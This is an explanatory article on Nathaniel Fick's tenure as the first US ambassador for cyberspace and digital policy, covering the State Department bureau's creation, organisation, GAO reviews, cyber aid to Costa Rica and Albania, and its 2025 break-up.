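# Nathaniel Fick and the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy

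## Why the State Department created the bureau and what Fick was appointed to do

Nathaniel Fick was the first head of the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which the US State Department opened on 4 April 2022 to lead American diplomacy on cybersecurity, the internet and digital technology. He held the post from September 2022 to January 2025 as an ambassador at large, a Senate-confirmed diplomat responsible for a subject instead of a country. The bureau had no basis in statute when he arrived. His job was to make it a lasting institution and to gain a larger role for the State Department in the government's decisions about technology.

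None of Fick's earlier jobs had been in diplomacy. According to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, he served as a Marine infantry and reconnaissance officer in Afghanistan and Iraq, led the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, from 2009 to 2012, and then ran the cybersecurity software company Endgame until Elastic bought it in 2019. In his first long interview in office, CyberScoop's *From ‘Generation Kill’ to driving digital diplomacy*, he said his belief in diplomacy as the "tool of first resort" came from the Marines, where he had lived with the results when diplomacy failed.

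### Cyber work before 2022

State Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that cyber diplomacy has no official definition, so GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) used a working one: efforts led by the State Department that support US interests in cyberspace abroad, through foreign aid and talks with other governments. According to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), the department considers the term to cover cybercrime, cybersecurity, the digital economy, development aid, internet freedom and internet governance. Much of the later dispute over the bureau arose because different offices were already responsible for different items on this broad list.

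In February 2011 the department set up an Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, attached to the secretary of state, to lead its cyber diplomacy and deal with other agencies. The Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, which had a division for international communications and information policy, handled internet governance, digital trade and data privacy. Internet freedom belonged largely to the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. The GAO director Latesha Love-Grayer told a House subcommittee in *Cyber Diplomacy* (2025) that this bureau established the Freedom Online Coalition, a forum of governments, in 2011 and also pays for projects run by civil-society groups. The Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs led on cybercrime and helped to fund the training that developing countries need before they can join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer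 crime. Because these offices were in separate branches of the department, no single office was responsible for a dispute over a foreign telecoms supplier, which is both a security matter and a trade matter.

GAO's audits indicate that the coordinator's office was still operating after 2017. Its officials supplied documents to the auditors for the 2021 report, and all of its positions moved into the new bureau in 2022. Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor*, however, says the Trump administration "dismantled" the office in 2017, and Politico Pro's *The State Department’s Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* also dates the old cyber office's closure to five years before the new bureau opened. The office's place in the hierarchy did change. According to the department, it reported informally to the under secretary for arms control and international security from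 mid-2018.

### The dispute over design

Legislation to bring this work together began in the House of Representatives, which passed the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2017, but the bill did not become law. A successor, introduced in January 2019, would have created a single office for international cybersecurity, the digital economy, internet freedom and cybercrime. The head of the office would have been the department's principal official on cyberspace and an adviser to the secretary. For the first four years, the head would have reported to the under secretary for political affairs or someone more senior. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2019, but the full House never considered it.

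In June 2019 the department told Congress that it planned something narrower, a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies with 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million. The bureau would have merged the coordinator's office with an arms-control office that worked on emerging security challenges. It would have reported to the arms-control under secretary and covered cyberspace security and the security side of new technologies. The economic bureau would have kept the digital economy.

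The department argued that cyberspace security belonged with its other international security work, and that placing it there would improve coordination with national-security agencies and build long-term technical expertise. Officials regarded the digital economy as a separate subject. On this view, a negotiation about state-sponsored hacking has more in common with arms control than with data privacy. The House sponsors, by contrast, thought the issues overlapped and needed one office and one senior official to represent them all.

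The best evidence for the sponsors' side came from the department's own files. Briefing slides from June 2018, which GAO obtained, listed four options for placing the work. It could go entirely under the under secretary for economic growth, the one for political affairs, or the one for arms control, or it could be split between arms control and economic growth. The department chose the split, although the slides had warned that it would not align the work cleanly under one bureau, could hamper coordination on economic questions with a cyber component, and could make it harder to reach a single position because two senior officials would each be responsible for part of the subject. The memo recommending the plan to the secretary did not explain how the department would handle these problems.

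GAO criticised the plan twice. In September 2020 it found that the department had not involved the other federal agencies that contribute to cyber diplomacy, and it recommended asking for their views to catch overlap and duplication early. The department refused, saying it was unaware of those agencies having consulted it before reorganising their own cyber offices. That complaint may have been fair, but it did not address the risk of duplication.

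In its January 2021 report, GAO examined the evidence for the proposal. When it asked for the supporting data, the department provided the slides and the memo. Neither contained analysis supporting the proposed resources, and the memo differed from the final plan on which offices to merge and on the bureau's mission. The department disagreed with GAO's account and said the coordinator's office had worked under the arms-control under secretary since mid-2018 without coordination problems. GAO replied that this did not rule out the problems predicted in the slides. It also could not check the claim because the department had given it no contacts in the other bureaus.

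Members of Congress had also objected to the plan. The secretary of state approved it anyway on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before the Biden administration took office, but the bureau still did not exist three weeks later.

The new administration reconsidered the bureau's design. In May and June 2021 the department met senior officials from the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office for cyber policy. It assessed its gaps in staff and skills and spent months reviewing proposals with people inside and outside the department. GAO counts both of its recommendations as implemented and credits them with the change. The change of administration probably mattered at least as much, because the department had flatly rejected the first recommendation months earlier.

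The idea of the bureau predates the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US commission on cyber strategy that often gets credit for it. Senator Angus King of Maine, who had worked on the commission, told the Senate in August 2022 that its recommendation had "been turned into" the Cyber Diplomacy Act. But the commission reported in March 2020, after the House had passed its 2017 bill and the department had announced its own plan. The commission combined elements of the House and department proposals, using the department's name for the bureau but recommending that its head report to the under secretary for political affairs or higher, as in the House bill of 2019.

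### From announcement to law

Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in October 2021. According to PubKGroup's *State Dept. to Create Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*, the plan needed congressional approval and included a new special envoy for critical and emerging technology. When the bureau opened in April 2022, Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, led it until the Senate could confirm an ambassador, The Hill reported.

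The bureau's design was much closer to the House's than to the department's 2019 plan. The bureau absorbed the coordinator's office and the economic bureau's communications division, added a unit for digital freedom, and reported to the deputy secretary. But the human rights, law-enforcement and arms-control bureaus stayed where they were, and officials told GAO that responsibility for cyber issues remained "deliberately shared" across the department. Fick would therefore have to negotiate within the department as well as outside it.

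Biden nominated Fick in June 2022, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the hearing on 3 August. In the transcript, *Nominations* (2022), King introduces Fick by arguing that the country needed someone in the post who "gets up every morning thinking about the international ramifications of cyber", and a law so that the office would not come and go with each administration.

When asked for his priorities, Fick described three concentric rings. The innermost was to build the team and a culture in which knowledge of technology helped a diplomat's career. The next was to assert the department's "rightful place" in the interagency process, where departments work out a common government position. Only the outer ring concerned foreign policy itself, beginning with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China.

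Fick set out his wider goals in his written *Opening Statement for Nathaniel Fick* (2022). He wanted to strengthen adherence to a framework of responsible behaviour in cyberspace that all UN members had endorsed, defend cross-border data flows and open technical standards, and promote digital freedom against governments that use technology for repression. But he wrote that norms do more to unite allies than to deter adversaries, so governments that attack others or shelter criminals would also have to face consequences.

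At the hearing, Senator Rob Portman of Ohio noted that the government already had a deputy national security adviser for cyber, a chief information security officer, a National Cyber Director and a head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He feared that when something went wrong, each would blame the others. He read out the law that makes the National Cyber Director the president's principal adviser on coordinating diplomatic efforts to develop norms in cyberspace, a role that looked very similar to Fick's. Fick answered that, as a company executive dealing with the government, he had found the White House, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency strongly present in the field, but the diplomats missing. He said he had known the leading officials for more than a decade and was confident that they could agree on "swim lanes", or separate responsibilities, that would last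 after they left office. His answer was reasonable, but it relied on personal relationships and a promise.

There were also milder doubts about how Fick would approach digital freedom. He had co-chaired a Council on Foreign Relations task force that declared the era of the global internet over in its report, and Axios found that experts were waiting to see what position he would take in office. When CyberScoop asked him about the concern that autumn, he conceded that as "a military guy" and a former cybersecurity chief executive he had to prove his credibility in parts of the portfolio.

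None of this slowed the nomination. The committee approved him by a bipartisan voice vote on 14 September, according to The Record's *Senate committee advances Fick nomination as State Department’s top cyber diplomat*. The full Senate confirmed him the next day, also by voice vote and without opposition, according to Fox Business' *Senate confirms first cyber ambassador*.

Congress wrote the bureau into law three months later. The Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2021, sometimes cited as the bureau's founding law, passed the House but not the Senate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee put a version of it into a bill authorising the State Department's work, and Congress then added the State Department provisions to the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2022. Until then a new administration could have closed the bureau without asking Congress to repeal anything.

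### The duties in the statute

The provision, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), gives the head of the bureau the rank of ambassador, requires Senate confirmation and lists twenty duties. The first is to serve as the "principal cyberspace policy official" in the department's senior management and as the secretary's adviser on cyberspace and digital issues. Related duties include representing the secretary when agencies set cyber priorities together and advising on the response to cyber incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

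A second group of duties concerns security. The head is to support international efforts to deter malicious cyber activity, coordinate diplomatic help for allies under attack, protect telecommunications infrastructure from foreign threats and help other countries build up their own capacity. The economic duties, which the 2019 plan would have left to another bureau, take up about as much of the list. They cover cross-border data flows, technical standards, radio spectrum, support for an internet not run by governments alone, and opposition to unreasonable foreign requirements on American companies. One duty covers human rights online, including freedom of speech and religion, and another is to make US diplomats better able to deal with cyberspace. The list does not mention artificial intelligence, although the secretary may assign further subjects.

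Under the statute, the head also "should" have demonstrated competence in both cyber policy and international diplomacy. Fick, who was already in office, had clearly demonstrated competence in cyber policy.

Fick could carry out several of his duties only with other agencies. He had to work with the National Cyber Director's office to fit the diplomatic side of cyber strategy into the overall strategy, with the Commerce Department on spectrum, and with "relevant executive branch agencies" when leading talks with foreign governments on cybercrime and the digital economy. A general clause adds the Department of Homeland Security and any other agency the National Cyber Director considers appropriate. Under another clause, nothing in the section changes the existing authority of any other agency or official. The U.S. Code made Fick the secretary's adviser on cyberspace and left the National Cyber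 Director as the president's adviser on cyber diplomacy, so the overlap Portman had complained about in August remained in December.

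## How the bureau was organised, staffed and funded

The cyber bureau had three policy units, a strategy office and, at its peak, just over 100 funded positions. Fick kept this structure until he left in January 2025, and the department dismantled it less than six months later.

### The units and the line to the deputy secretary

Two units did most of the policy work, each with 37 staff when GAO reviewed the bureau in January 2024. One of them, International Cyberspace Security, represented the United States in UN, regional and bilateral talks on how governments should behave in cyberspace, and worked with allies on joint responses to cyberattacks.

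International Information and Communications Policy, also with 37 staff, promoted competitive and secure telecommunications networks, including 5G, and protected them through licensing, sanctions enforcement and supply chain checks. It also covered internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy. A team within it handled relations with individual countries and regions.

The Digital Freedom unit had six people, who worked on privacy, human rights and government interference online. In April 2023 Fick told the Defense Writers Group (2023), made up of journalists who cover national security, that the unit was "a horizontal rather than a vertical". He meant that it was supposed to ensure that everyone else's policies rested on rights and values. With so few staff, it could advise the other units but could hardly run large programmes of its own.

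The strategy office handled planning, the press, public diplomacy and relations with Congress. It also managed the bureau's foreign aid programmes, which drew on separate funds.

The three policy units had 80 people in total. In 2019 the department had proposed the same number for a bureau that covered only security, so the broader bureau had a similar number of staff to cover many more subjects.

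Fick reported to the deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, the department's second-ranking official. Many bureaus report instead to an under secretary responsible for a single field, such as arms control or economic growth. The cyber bureau's work cut across several of those fields, from Russian intrusions to rules on data transfers, and an under secretary would have had little reason to give priority to issues outside his or her own field. The deputy secretary ranked above the under secretaries and could settle disagreements between them. Fick told the Defense Writers Group that the arrangement was an attempt to "incubate something inside a big bureaucracy that will endure".

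### Budget and hiring

The bureau's operating money came from Diplomatic Programs, the State Department's main operating account. The bureau opened halfway through fiscal 2022, and the department allocated it $18 million and 92 positions for that year.

The figures for fiscal 2023 conflict. GAO's 2024 report put the bureau's allocation at $21 million, but its April 2025 testimony gave about $24 million and 108 positions for both 2023 and 2024, without explaining the change. The Center for Presidential Transition's description of Fick's post, *Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy*, lists $20.65 million and 99 direct positions for 2023, which is close to GAO's lower figure. The department may have added money and posts later in the year, but that is a guess. For 2025, the department asked Congress for about $25 million and two more positions.

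Fick gave a higher count in April 2023, when he said the bureau had 115 people "with another 30 or so to go", for a total of about 145. His count may have included contractors or staff on loan from other offices, who would not be counted as funded positions. But the number of funded positions did not rise in 2024, and the 2025 request would barely have changed it, so the operating budget does not show that the bureau ever came close to 145 people.

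Fick could recruit from outside government under a special authority in the defence act that wrote the bureau into law. The act let the bureau make 25 hires in the excepted service, the part of the civil service that agencies can fill without the usual competitive procedure. Fick called this an "end run around a lot of the bureaucracy of the hiring process" and said the bureau was making full use of it. The 25 hires would have filled almost a quarter of the bureau's 108 positions.

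He wanted these recruits to have "commercial sensibility" as well as technical knowledge. They had to be able to draw up a joint plan with a company and understand what would work commercially, without the company treating them as "the Fed". He argued that the government does not develop most of the technology, train most of the specialists or own most of the networks it wants to protect. A diplomat helping an ally after a cyberattack therefore needs software companies to take part.

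Fick said that as a chief executive he used to lose interest when officials talked about public-private partnership, but the war in Ukraine changed his mind. Companies helped the Ukrainian government move its systems to the cloud before the 2022 invasion, and afterwards software vendors adjusted and patched their products quickly enough to blunt Russian attacks.

The bureau had other ways to recruit, including a direct-hire authority and a fellowship programme for information technology specialists. But Fick told GAO that competing with private employers for people with the right skills would be a challenge. In January 2024 officials said the bureau was fully operational but still lacked the staff it needed to grow.

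### GAO's review

GAO's 2024 report was the most thorough outside examination of the bureau during Fick's term. The audit ran from November 2021, before the bureau opened, to January 2024. The auditors read the department's implementation plan, strategy review and workforce plan, and interviewed officials and people from non-governmental organisations. The department also answered detailed questions in writing. The auditors then compared the way the department had set up the bureau with the items they considered relevant in GAO's 2018 list of good practices for government reorganisations.

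They chose eight practices: leadership, accountability, an implementation team, an implementation plan, employee engagement, diversity, workforce planning and recruitment. They judged that the department had addressed all eight.

GAO's tests for leadership and employee engagement were easy to pass. The department had made Fick, his principal deputy and the bureau's executive director responsible for the reform, and had engaged staff through a retreat, monthly town halls and weekly calls. The tests for accountability and workforce planning required more work. The bureau set goals with milestones and reviewed its progress every quarter. It also identified the skills it needed and surveyed staff to find the gaps.

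The results show that the department planned this bureau far more carefully than the one it proposed in 2019. None of the eight practices measures whether American cyber diplomacy became more effective.

GAO relied mainly on officials' accounts to assess the bureau's effects. One official said that having an ambassador in charge had given the bureau access to more senior people in foreign governments. GAO's example of such contact was Fick's leadership of the US delegation to a meeting of G20 digital ministers in Bengaluru in August 2023. Officials also said that the merger had reduced bureaucracy and given cyber issues more weight within the department. Fick reported that a session on cyber at the 2023 conference of US ambassadors had been full.

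GAO concluded that the new structure had "helped to better position State to achieve its cyber diplomacy goals". The auditors could check from documents that plans and procedures existed. Their evidence on the bureau's influence and status came largely from people who worked there or had helped to create it. Those accounts are plausible, and a minister will probably find time for an ambassador sooner than for an office coordinator, but a full conference session is weak evidence of influence.

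The review also found that the merger had not resolved an overlap between the Digital Freedom unit and the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, which both worked on free speech online and fair access to the internet. Officially, the cyber bureau contributed technical expertise, helped other offices align their positions and worked with partner countries on joint statements, while the human rights bureau conducted its own diplomacy on internet freedom. But both bureaus dealt with foreign governments on the same subject, so little separated their roles.

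Officials said they settled such questions case by case, through regular meetings and informal conversations, and that this helped avoid conflicts. That can work well while the people involved get along, but it gave neither bureau a firm rule to rely on. Officials called clarifying roles "an ongoing challenge".

Latesha Love-Grayer, a director at GAO, testified to Congress on 29 April 2025 that GAO had not assessed the bureau's progress towards the goals of its 2024 international strategy, and that it was too early to tell whether the bureau's work was producing measurable results. By then the State Department had announced that it would break up the structure GAO had reviewed.

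### The 2025 reorganisation

Jennifer Bachus, who had led the bureau before Fick arrived, became its acting head again when he left. On 22 April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a department-wide reorganisation that would close 132 offices and cut about 15% of domestic staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. The plan moved the cyber bureau from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic growth. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats in the arms-control wing, whose subjects included cybersecurity and the spread of artificial intelligence.

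A district court blocked the layoffs, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in July, and the department announced around 1,350 job cuts within days. On 11 July it dismissed nine to 11 people from the cyber bureau, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. They included two people from the strategy office and five of the eight who handled bilateral and regional affairs, one of whom was that team's director.

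The department also moved to dismiss Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for international cyberspace security. She had the right to appeal as a member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of senior career managers. Sources for Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* disagreed about whether she had received a termination notice or gone on administrative leave. The department reassigned Bachus, which left the bureau without a leader.

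The dismissals came to about a tenth of the bureau's funded positions. More people left by accepting deferred resignation or early retirement, according to the CyberScoop opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*. The transfers removed many more. The article dates the break-up to 1 July, ten days before the dismissals.

The department moved International Cyberspace Security to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. It in effect closed the Digital Freedom unit and sent many of its staff to the under secretary for public diplomacy. It also divided the strategy office. The team that managed foreign cyber aid stayed in the cyber bureau, while the strategy and communications staff joined the personal staff of the under secretary for economic growth. International Information and Communications Policy, which had lost most of its bilateral team, was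 the only policy unit that stayed in the bureau. By GAO's 2024 headcounts, it had 37 of the bureau's original 80 policy staff before the dismissals.

The department had planned to turn the bureau into a larger one for science and technology, which would absorb the staff of the emerging-technology office and an office for scientific cooperation. But a former official told Nextgov/FCW that the July cuts largely eliminated both offices, along with AI specialists and quantum scientists the bureau had expected to receive.

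### The arguments over the break-up

A department spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the reorganisation would make the department "more accountable, more accessible, and more transparent". The spokesperson said many of the offices the department planned to eliminate had been set up for needs that no longer applied, had strayed from their original purpose or were "simply duplicative". Spokespeople also said the cuts would streamline operations and match the workforce to changing foreign-policy priorities.

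These were reasons for changing the whole department, and they fit some parts of the cyber bureau better than others. The charge of duplication had some merit for the Digital Freedom unit, which had a documented overlap with the human rights bureau, and for emerging technology, where officials had acknowledged an overlap with the special envoy's work. But duplication does not explain the removal of the security division, which left two bureaus working on cybersecurity where there had been one. It is also hard to see how the bureau's purpose could be outdated when Congress had set out its duties less than three years earlier.

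Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, objected most to separating the security division from the communications division. Cyber and digital issues depend on one another, he told Cybersecurity Dive, and putting them in separate and lower reporting chains was "a recipe for turf wars and uncoordinated and ineffective policy". When Rubio announced the plan in April, Painter had also warned that "hard security issues" would probably get less attention under an economic under secretary.

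The bureau's programme for responding quickly to cyberattacks abroad could get experts to a partner country in as little as two days, according to CyberScoop. After the break-up, the cyberattack specialists belonged to the arms-control wing and the managers of cyber aid to the economic wing. If the two wings disagreed about which country to help first, neither under secretary could overrule the other, so the dispute would have to go higher. One person familiar with the changes said it was unclear whether the programme would remain effective.

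Painter had run the bureau's predecessor, so he was not a neutral judge. But the department had given a similar warning in its 2018 briefing slides about dividing the work between the arms-control and economic under secretaries, and the 2025 arrangement is close to that division. Adam Segal, who directs digital policy research at the Council on Foreign Relations, also expected "fragmentation and turf battles" and told Cybersecurity Dive that the department had created the bureau partly to prevent them.

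Senator Angus King said in a statement to Nextgov/FCW that splitting the portfolio to concentrate on economic issues would weaken the bureau's authority on national security and contradict the "clear statutory language" that Congress had written.

### The Bureau of Emerging Threats and Fick's successor

By April 2026, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered Adam Cassady's nomination to succeed Fick, the Bureau of Emerging Threats was operating with staff from Fick's old bureau. Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that it had absorbed "a significant amount" of the cyber bureau's cyber and emerging technology talent. She reminded Cassady of the ambassador's statutory duties, including helping to deter and counter adversaries, and asked whether he would ensure that the cyber bureau followed its mandate from Congress. Cassady promised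 he would but did not explain how he would direct work that now belonged to another bureau.

The committee's Republican chairman, James Risch of Idaho, emphasised what the bureau had gained, telling Cassady that he would be responsible for an expanded science and technology mission, including parts of the administration's AI Action Plan, technology agreements with other countries and the security of undersea infrastructure. In written answers, Cassady said that the merger with science and technology policy had "increased collaboration, strengthened focus, and reduced overlap". He gave no example of the overlap, and he was defending the policy of the administration that had nominated him. His claim is plausible for emerging technology, which now had one bureau in charge, but it does not address Painter's objection about cybersecurity.

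Cassady came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, where he was deputy administrator, and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission. This background suited the communications division, the only policy unit the bureau had kept. Many of the plans in his written answers also concerned that division's work, such as American participation in standards bodies and preparations for the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments negotiate the use of radio spectrum.

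The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, more than 18 months after Fick's departure. The vote covered more than 70 nominees at once, so the narrow margin is little evidence of what senators thought of him or the post.

Cassady's authority was less certain than Fick's had been. Matishak (2026) wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was unclear how much influence he would have after the reorganisation, and Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) described his purview as "not entirely clear". By law he was the secretary's adviser on all of cyberspace, but the department's specialists in cyberattacks reported to a different under secretary.

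## How cybersecurity, digital policy and AI were brought together

Fick wanted a single bureau to handle three subjects that the State Department had long kept apart and would separate again in 2025. In April 2023 he listed them for the Defense Writers Group as cybersecurity, digital policy and emerging technology. He used "digital policy" to mean the cables, data centres, satellites and wireless networks that carry the internet. Emerging technology included AI, quantum science and biotechnology.

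### The case for one portfolio

In his autumn 2022 interview with CyberScoop, Fick said it was a mistake to treat technology as one more field of diplomacy beside East Asia or arms control. He called it a "lateral cross-cutting substrate" that affects all of them. This is a good reason to teach every diplomat something about technology, but a weaker reason to give the subject to one bureau, since economics also affects most of diplomacy and the department spreads that work over many offices.

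Fick's argument about national power was a stronger reason to combine these fields. He told the Defense Writers Group that a country's ability to innovate had become a foundation of its power, like its geography or demography, and that economic output and military capacity were increasingly "downstream" of it. If he is right, decisions about telecoms suppliers and chip factories are also security decisions.

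Fick's main example was wireless equipment. In 1993, he said, American, South Korean and West European companies together had what felt like an unassailable lead. He named Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung, Alcatel, Lucent, Bell Labs and Motorola. He said their governments then lost focus and failed to cooperate, while China combined stolen intellectual property with subsidies for its equipment maker Huawei and "ran the table". He believed China was using the same method in other technologies, and said the thought of it in synthetic biology gave him "chills". He wanted the United States and its partners to identify the fields in which they still led and work with the companies to defend them.

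This history is simplified. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung still compete with Huawei, and Fick said little about the business decisions of the companies that fell behind. But the example explains why he wanted the subjects handled together. Security specialists deal with the theft of designs, economic officials deal with subsidies, and telecoms diplomats and aid managers can influence which network a poorer country buys.

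He also thought that warnings about China would not persuade such countries. At a February 2023 event covered by The Washington Times (2023), he said internet governance "should not be all anti-Russia or anti-China", because that message did not appeal to nonaligned states, and he preferred to offer them something better.

### Costa Rica

Costa Rica became Fick's main example of such an offer. On 17 April 2022 hackers began an attack on its government that lasted more than two months. They targeted over 30 ministries, according to *Cyber Attacks in Costa Rica Expose a Regional Threat*, a podcast from AS/COA, a forum on Latin American affairs. The state could not pay its employees, trade stopped, and clinics cancelled thousands of appointments. Conti, a pro-Russian criminal gang, demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay, and the attacks cost the country roughly $30 million a day.

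Another Russian gang, Hive, claimed a second attack soon after, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023). A senior US official told reporters that the Costa Rican government linked the attacks to its strong support for Ukraine.

The United States sent some help quickly, and a larger package followed in March 2023, when Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, travelled to Costa Rica to announce $25 million (Watson, 2023, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*). Most of the money was for a national security operations centre, according to The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*. Staff at such a centre watch government networks for intrusions and direct the response. The package also covered software licences, equipment and technical experts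 to work alongside Costa Rican officials.

The department then gave Costa Rica technical advice on equipment for its future 5G network, and department officials told GAO they expected the country to sign contracts with "trusted" suppliers. The department uses this term, which in practice excludes Huawei, for companies that operate mainly in countries with independent courts and are free from control by an authoritarian government.

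Shortly before the 2024 US election, Fick told CyberScoop that the Costa Rican government had taken a "pretty hard stand on trusted vendors", which he admitted was provocative in some ways (*Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and ‘urgent’ — amid ‘alarming’ hybrid attacks*). It had also hosted a conference to make the case to its neighbours. Fick was due to attend a two-day regional 5G workshop in Costa Rica in April 2024, according to A.M. Costa Rica's *U.S. Ambassador visits Costa Rica to meet President Chaves* (2024).

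The work involved most of the bureau. Its security diplomats dealt with the attacks and the other agencies that could respond to them, its telecoms staff knew about 5G suppliers, and its strategy office managed foreign aid. The tasks also supported one another. A monitoring centre is less useful if a country cannot trust the equipment that carries its data, and the country will probably listen more closely to advice about suppliers from a government that has just helped it recover. Others outside the bureau also took part, including the White House official who announced the money.

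Fick also said the policy had attracted business. He told CyberScoop that as companies moved their supply chains, Costa Rica's profile was rising because they had "conviction in the steadfastness" of its government on these points. That claim calls for caution, because Intel had reopened its Costa Rican chip plant in 2020, two years before the ransomware attack, with an initial investment of $350 million, according to the Dutch enterprise agency RVO (2024). The US government also had its own reasons to want chips from outside Asia. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Aims to Become a Semiconductor Hub with U.S. Backing* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had endorsed the country as a key partner in the industry. The stand on vendors may have reassured some investors, but Fick named no company that had invested because of it.

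The attacks continued despite the aid. In 2024 ransomware hit RECOPE, Costa Rica's state oil refinery, and the State Department used its new rapid-response programme, FALCON, for the first time. Fick justified the programme by saying that other US teams could investigate an incident abroad but "cannot fix what they find", as quoted in Halcyon's *Ransomware Attack on Costa Rica Refinery Tests New US Response Program*. The Costa Rican minister responsible for technology said the American experts had "helped us tremendously" in identifying the type of attack. Both officials had an interest in calling the response a success, and Halcyon sells protection against ransomware.

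### Albania and the telecommunication union

Albania, a NATO member, asked for help in July 2022 after Iranian hackers attacked its government networks, including the website where citizens paid taxes and renewed driving licences. Fick said Iran was punishing Albania for sheltering the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The United States sent technical teams, imposed sanctions on Iran and gathered statements from NATO and the EU condemning the attack. Fick recalled in the Tools and Weapons podcast episode *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024) that after he flew to Tirana, one of his first conversations was with a member of Microsoft's incident-response team in the hotel lobby.

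Fick said the United States was helping Albania to remind Iran that it had attacked a NATO member, and because NATO countries share information, so one badly defended network puts the rest at risk. In April 2023 he put the aid at $25 million, although the US ambassador to Albania had already spoken of $50 million. The department later put it at over $50 million for civilian and military agencies together, so Fick may have been counting only part of it.

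On his first diplomatic trip, to Bucharest in autumn 2022, Fick sought votes for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American candidate for secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards and radio spectrum. Her opponent was a former Russian deputy telecoms minister who had also been a Huawei executive. Security mattered in the election because Fick wanted the agency to favour open and secure networks over more authoritarian designs. Bogdan-Martin won, and Fick called it the bureau's "first win", though he acknowledged that the US government had campaigned for a long time and he had joined only in the final days.

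### A dedicated aid fund

The aid to Albania and Costa Rica came through existing channels, which Fick told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023 were not built for the pace of hackers. The $25 million for Costa Rica came eleven months after the first attack. Much American aid also could not go to foreign armies or police forces, although these handle cybersecurity in many countries.

He therefore asked for a separate account for cyber, digital and emerging technology, and compared it to the counterterrorism aid account the government used after the attacks of September 2001. He would not name a sum, but ruled out giving every country $25 million, which would have cost about $4.8 billion. He said that ideally most of the money would come from cuts to other programmes, because governments add programmes more easily than they end them.

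Fick was already discussing the idea with Congress, where he saw broad support in both parties. Congress created the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund in the Department of State Authorization Act of 2023 and paid for it through the 2024 appropriations act. The fund had $50 million, less than the combined packages for Albania and Costa Rica. Fick told CyberScoop in 2024 that he wanted future budgets to increase it several times over, not by 10% or 20%.

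The bureau also received part of a larger fund under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law on semiconductor manufacturing. That fund gave the State Department $100 million a year for five years to spend on secure telecoms networks and chip supply chains rather than emergencies.

In January 2025 the White House suspended foreign aid worldwide, which directly affected the part of Fick's model that depended on money. Nextgov/FCW reported in July that the bureau had remained active on agreements to contain commercial spyware, so *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, published in the newsletter notsoforeignpolicy, goes too far in saying that the suspension halted all work at the department overnight.

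### The 2024 strategy and digital solidarity

Congress had also told the bureau to write an international strategy. Secretary Blinken released it in May 2024 at the RSA cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. Fick told foreign journalists that it was the first refresh of US international strategy on these issues in more than a decade (U.S. State Department transcript, *The United States’ International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy*, 2024). His description leaves out a cyberspace strategy the department published in 2016, which GAO listed in its 2025 testimony.

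The central idea of the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) is digital solidarity, which the department defines as a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and provide mutual support. The department argues that countries that respect rights in their use of technology are safer and richer if they cooperate.

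Under the first of three principles, the United States should offer a positive vision of technology, grounded in international law. Under the second, it should treat cybersecurity, development and innovation together, because a country cannot benefit from digital services that it has not secured. Under the third, it should apply diplomacy to the whole system, from undersea cables to AI. The second and third are essentially Fick's case for handling these issues in one portfolio.

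The department set out four areas of action for the next three to five years:

- Build open and secure infrastructure, including 5G, cloud services, satellites and the undersea cables that carry more than 95% of the world's digital traffic.
- Bring partners' rules on data, technical standards and AI closer together.
- Promote responsible behaviour by states, help the victims of attacks and impose costs on the attackers.
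- Train foreign officials and strengthen their defences, using the new aid fund where speed matters.

Solidarity has limits in the second area. The department warned that even close partners had embraced "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own data and technology. It promised to argue against digital services taxes, fees for heavy users of networks and laws that keep data within national borders, which it regards as barriers that can harm growth and security. These measures also tend to cost American technology companies money, so an allied government could reasonably think the policy serves those companies more than it serves the ally. Fick had heard similar complaints, and said on *Tools and Weapons* that even close allies had often disagreed with US policy on earlier technologies.

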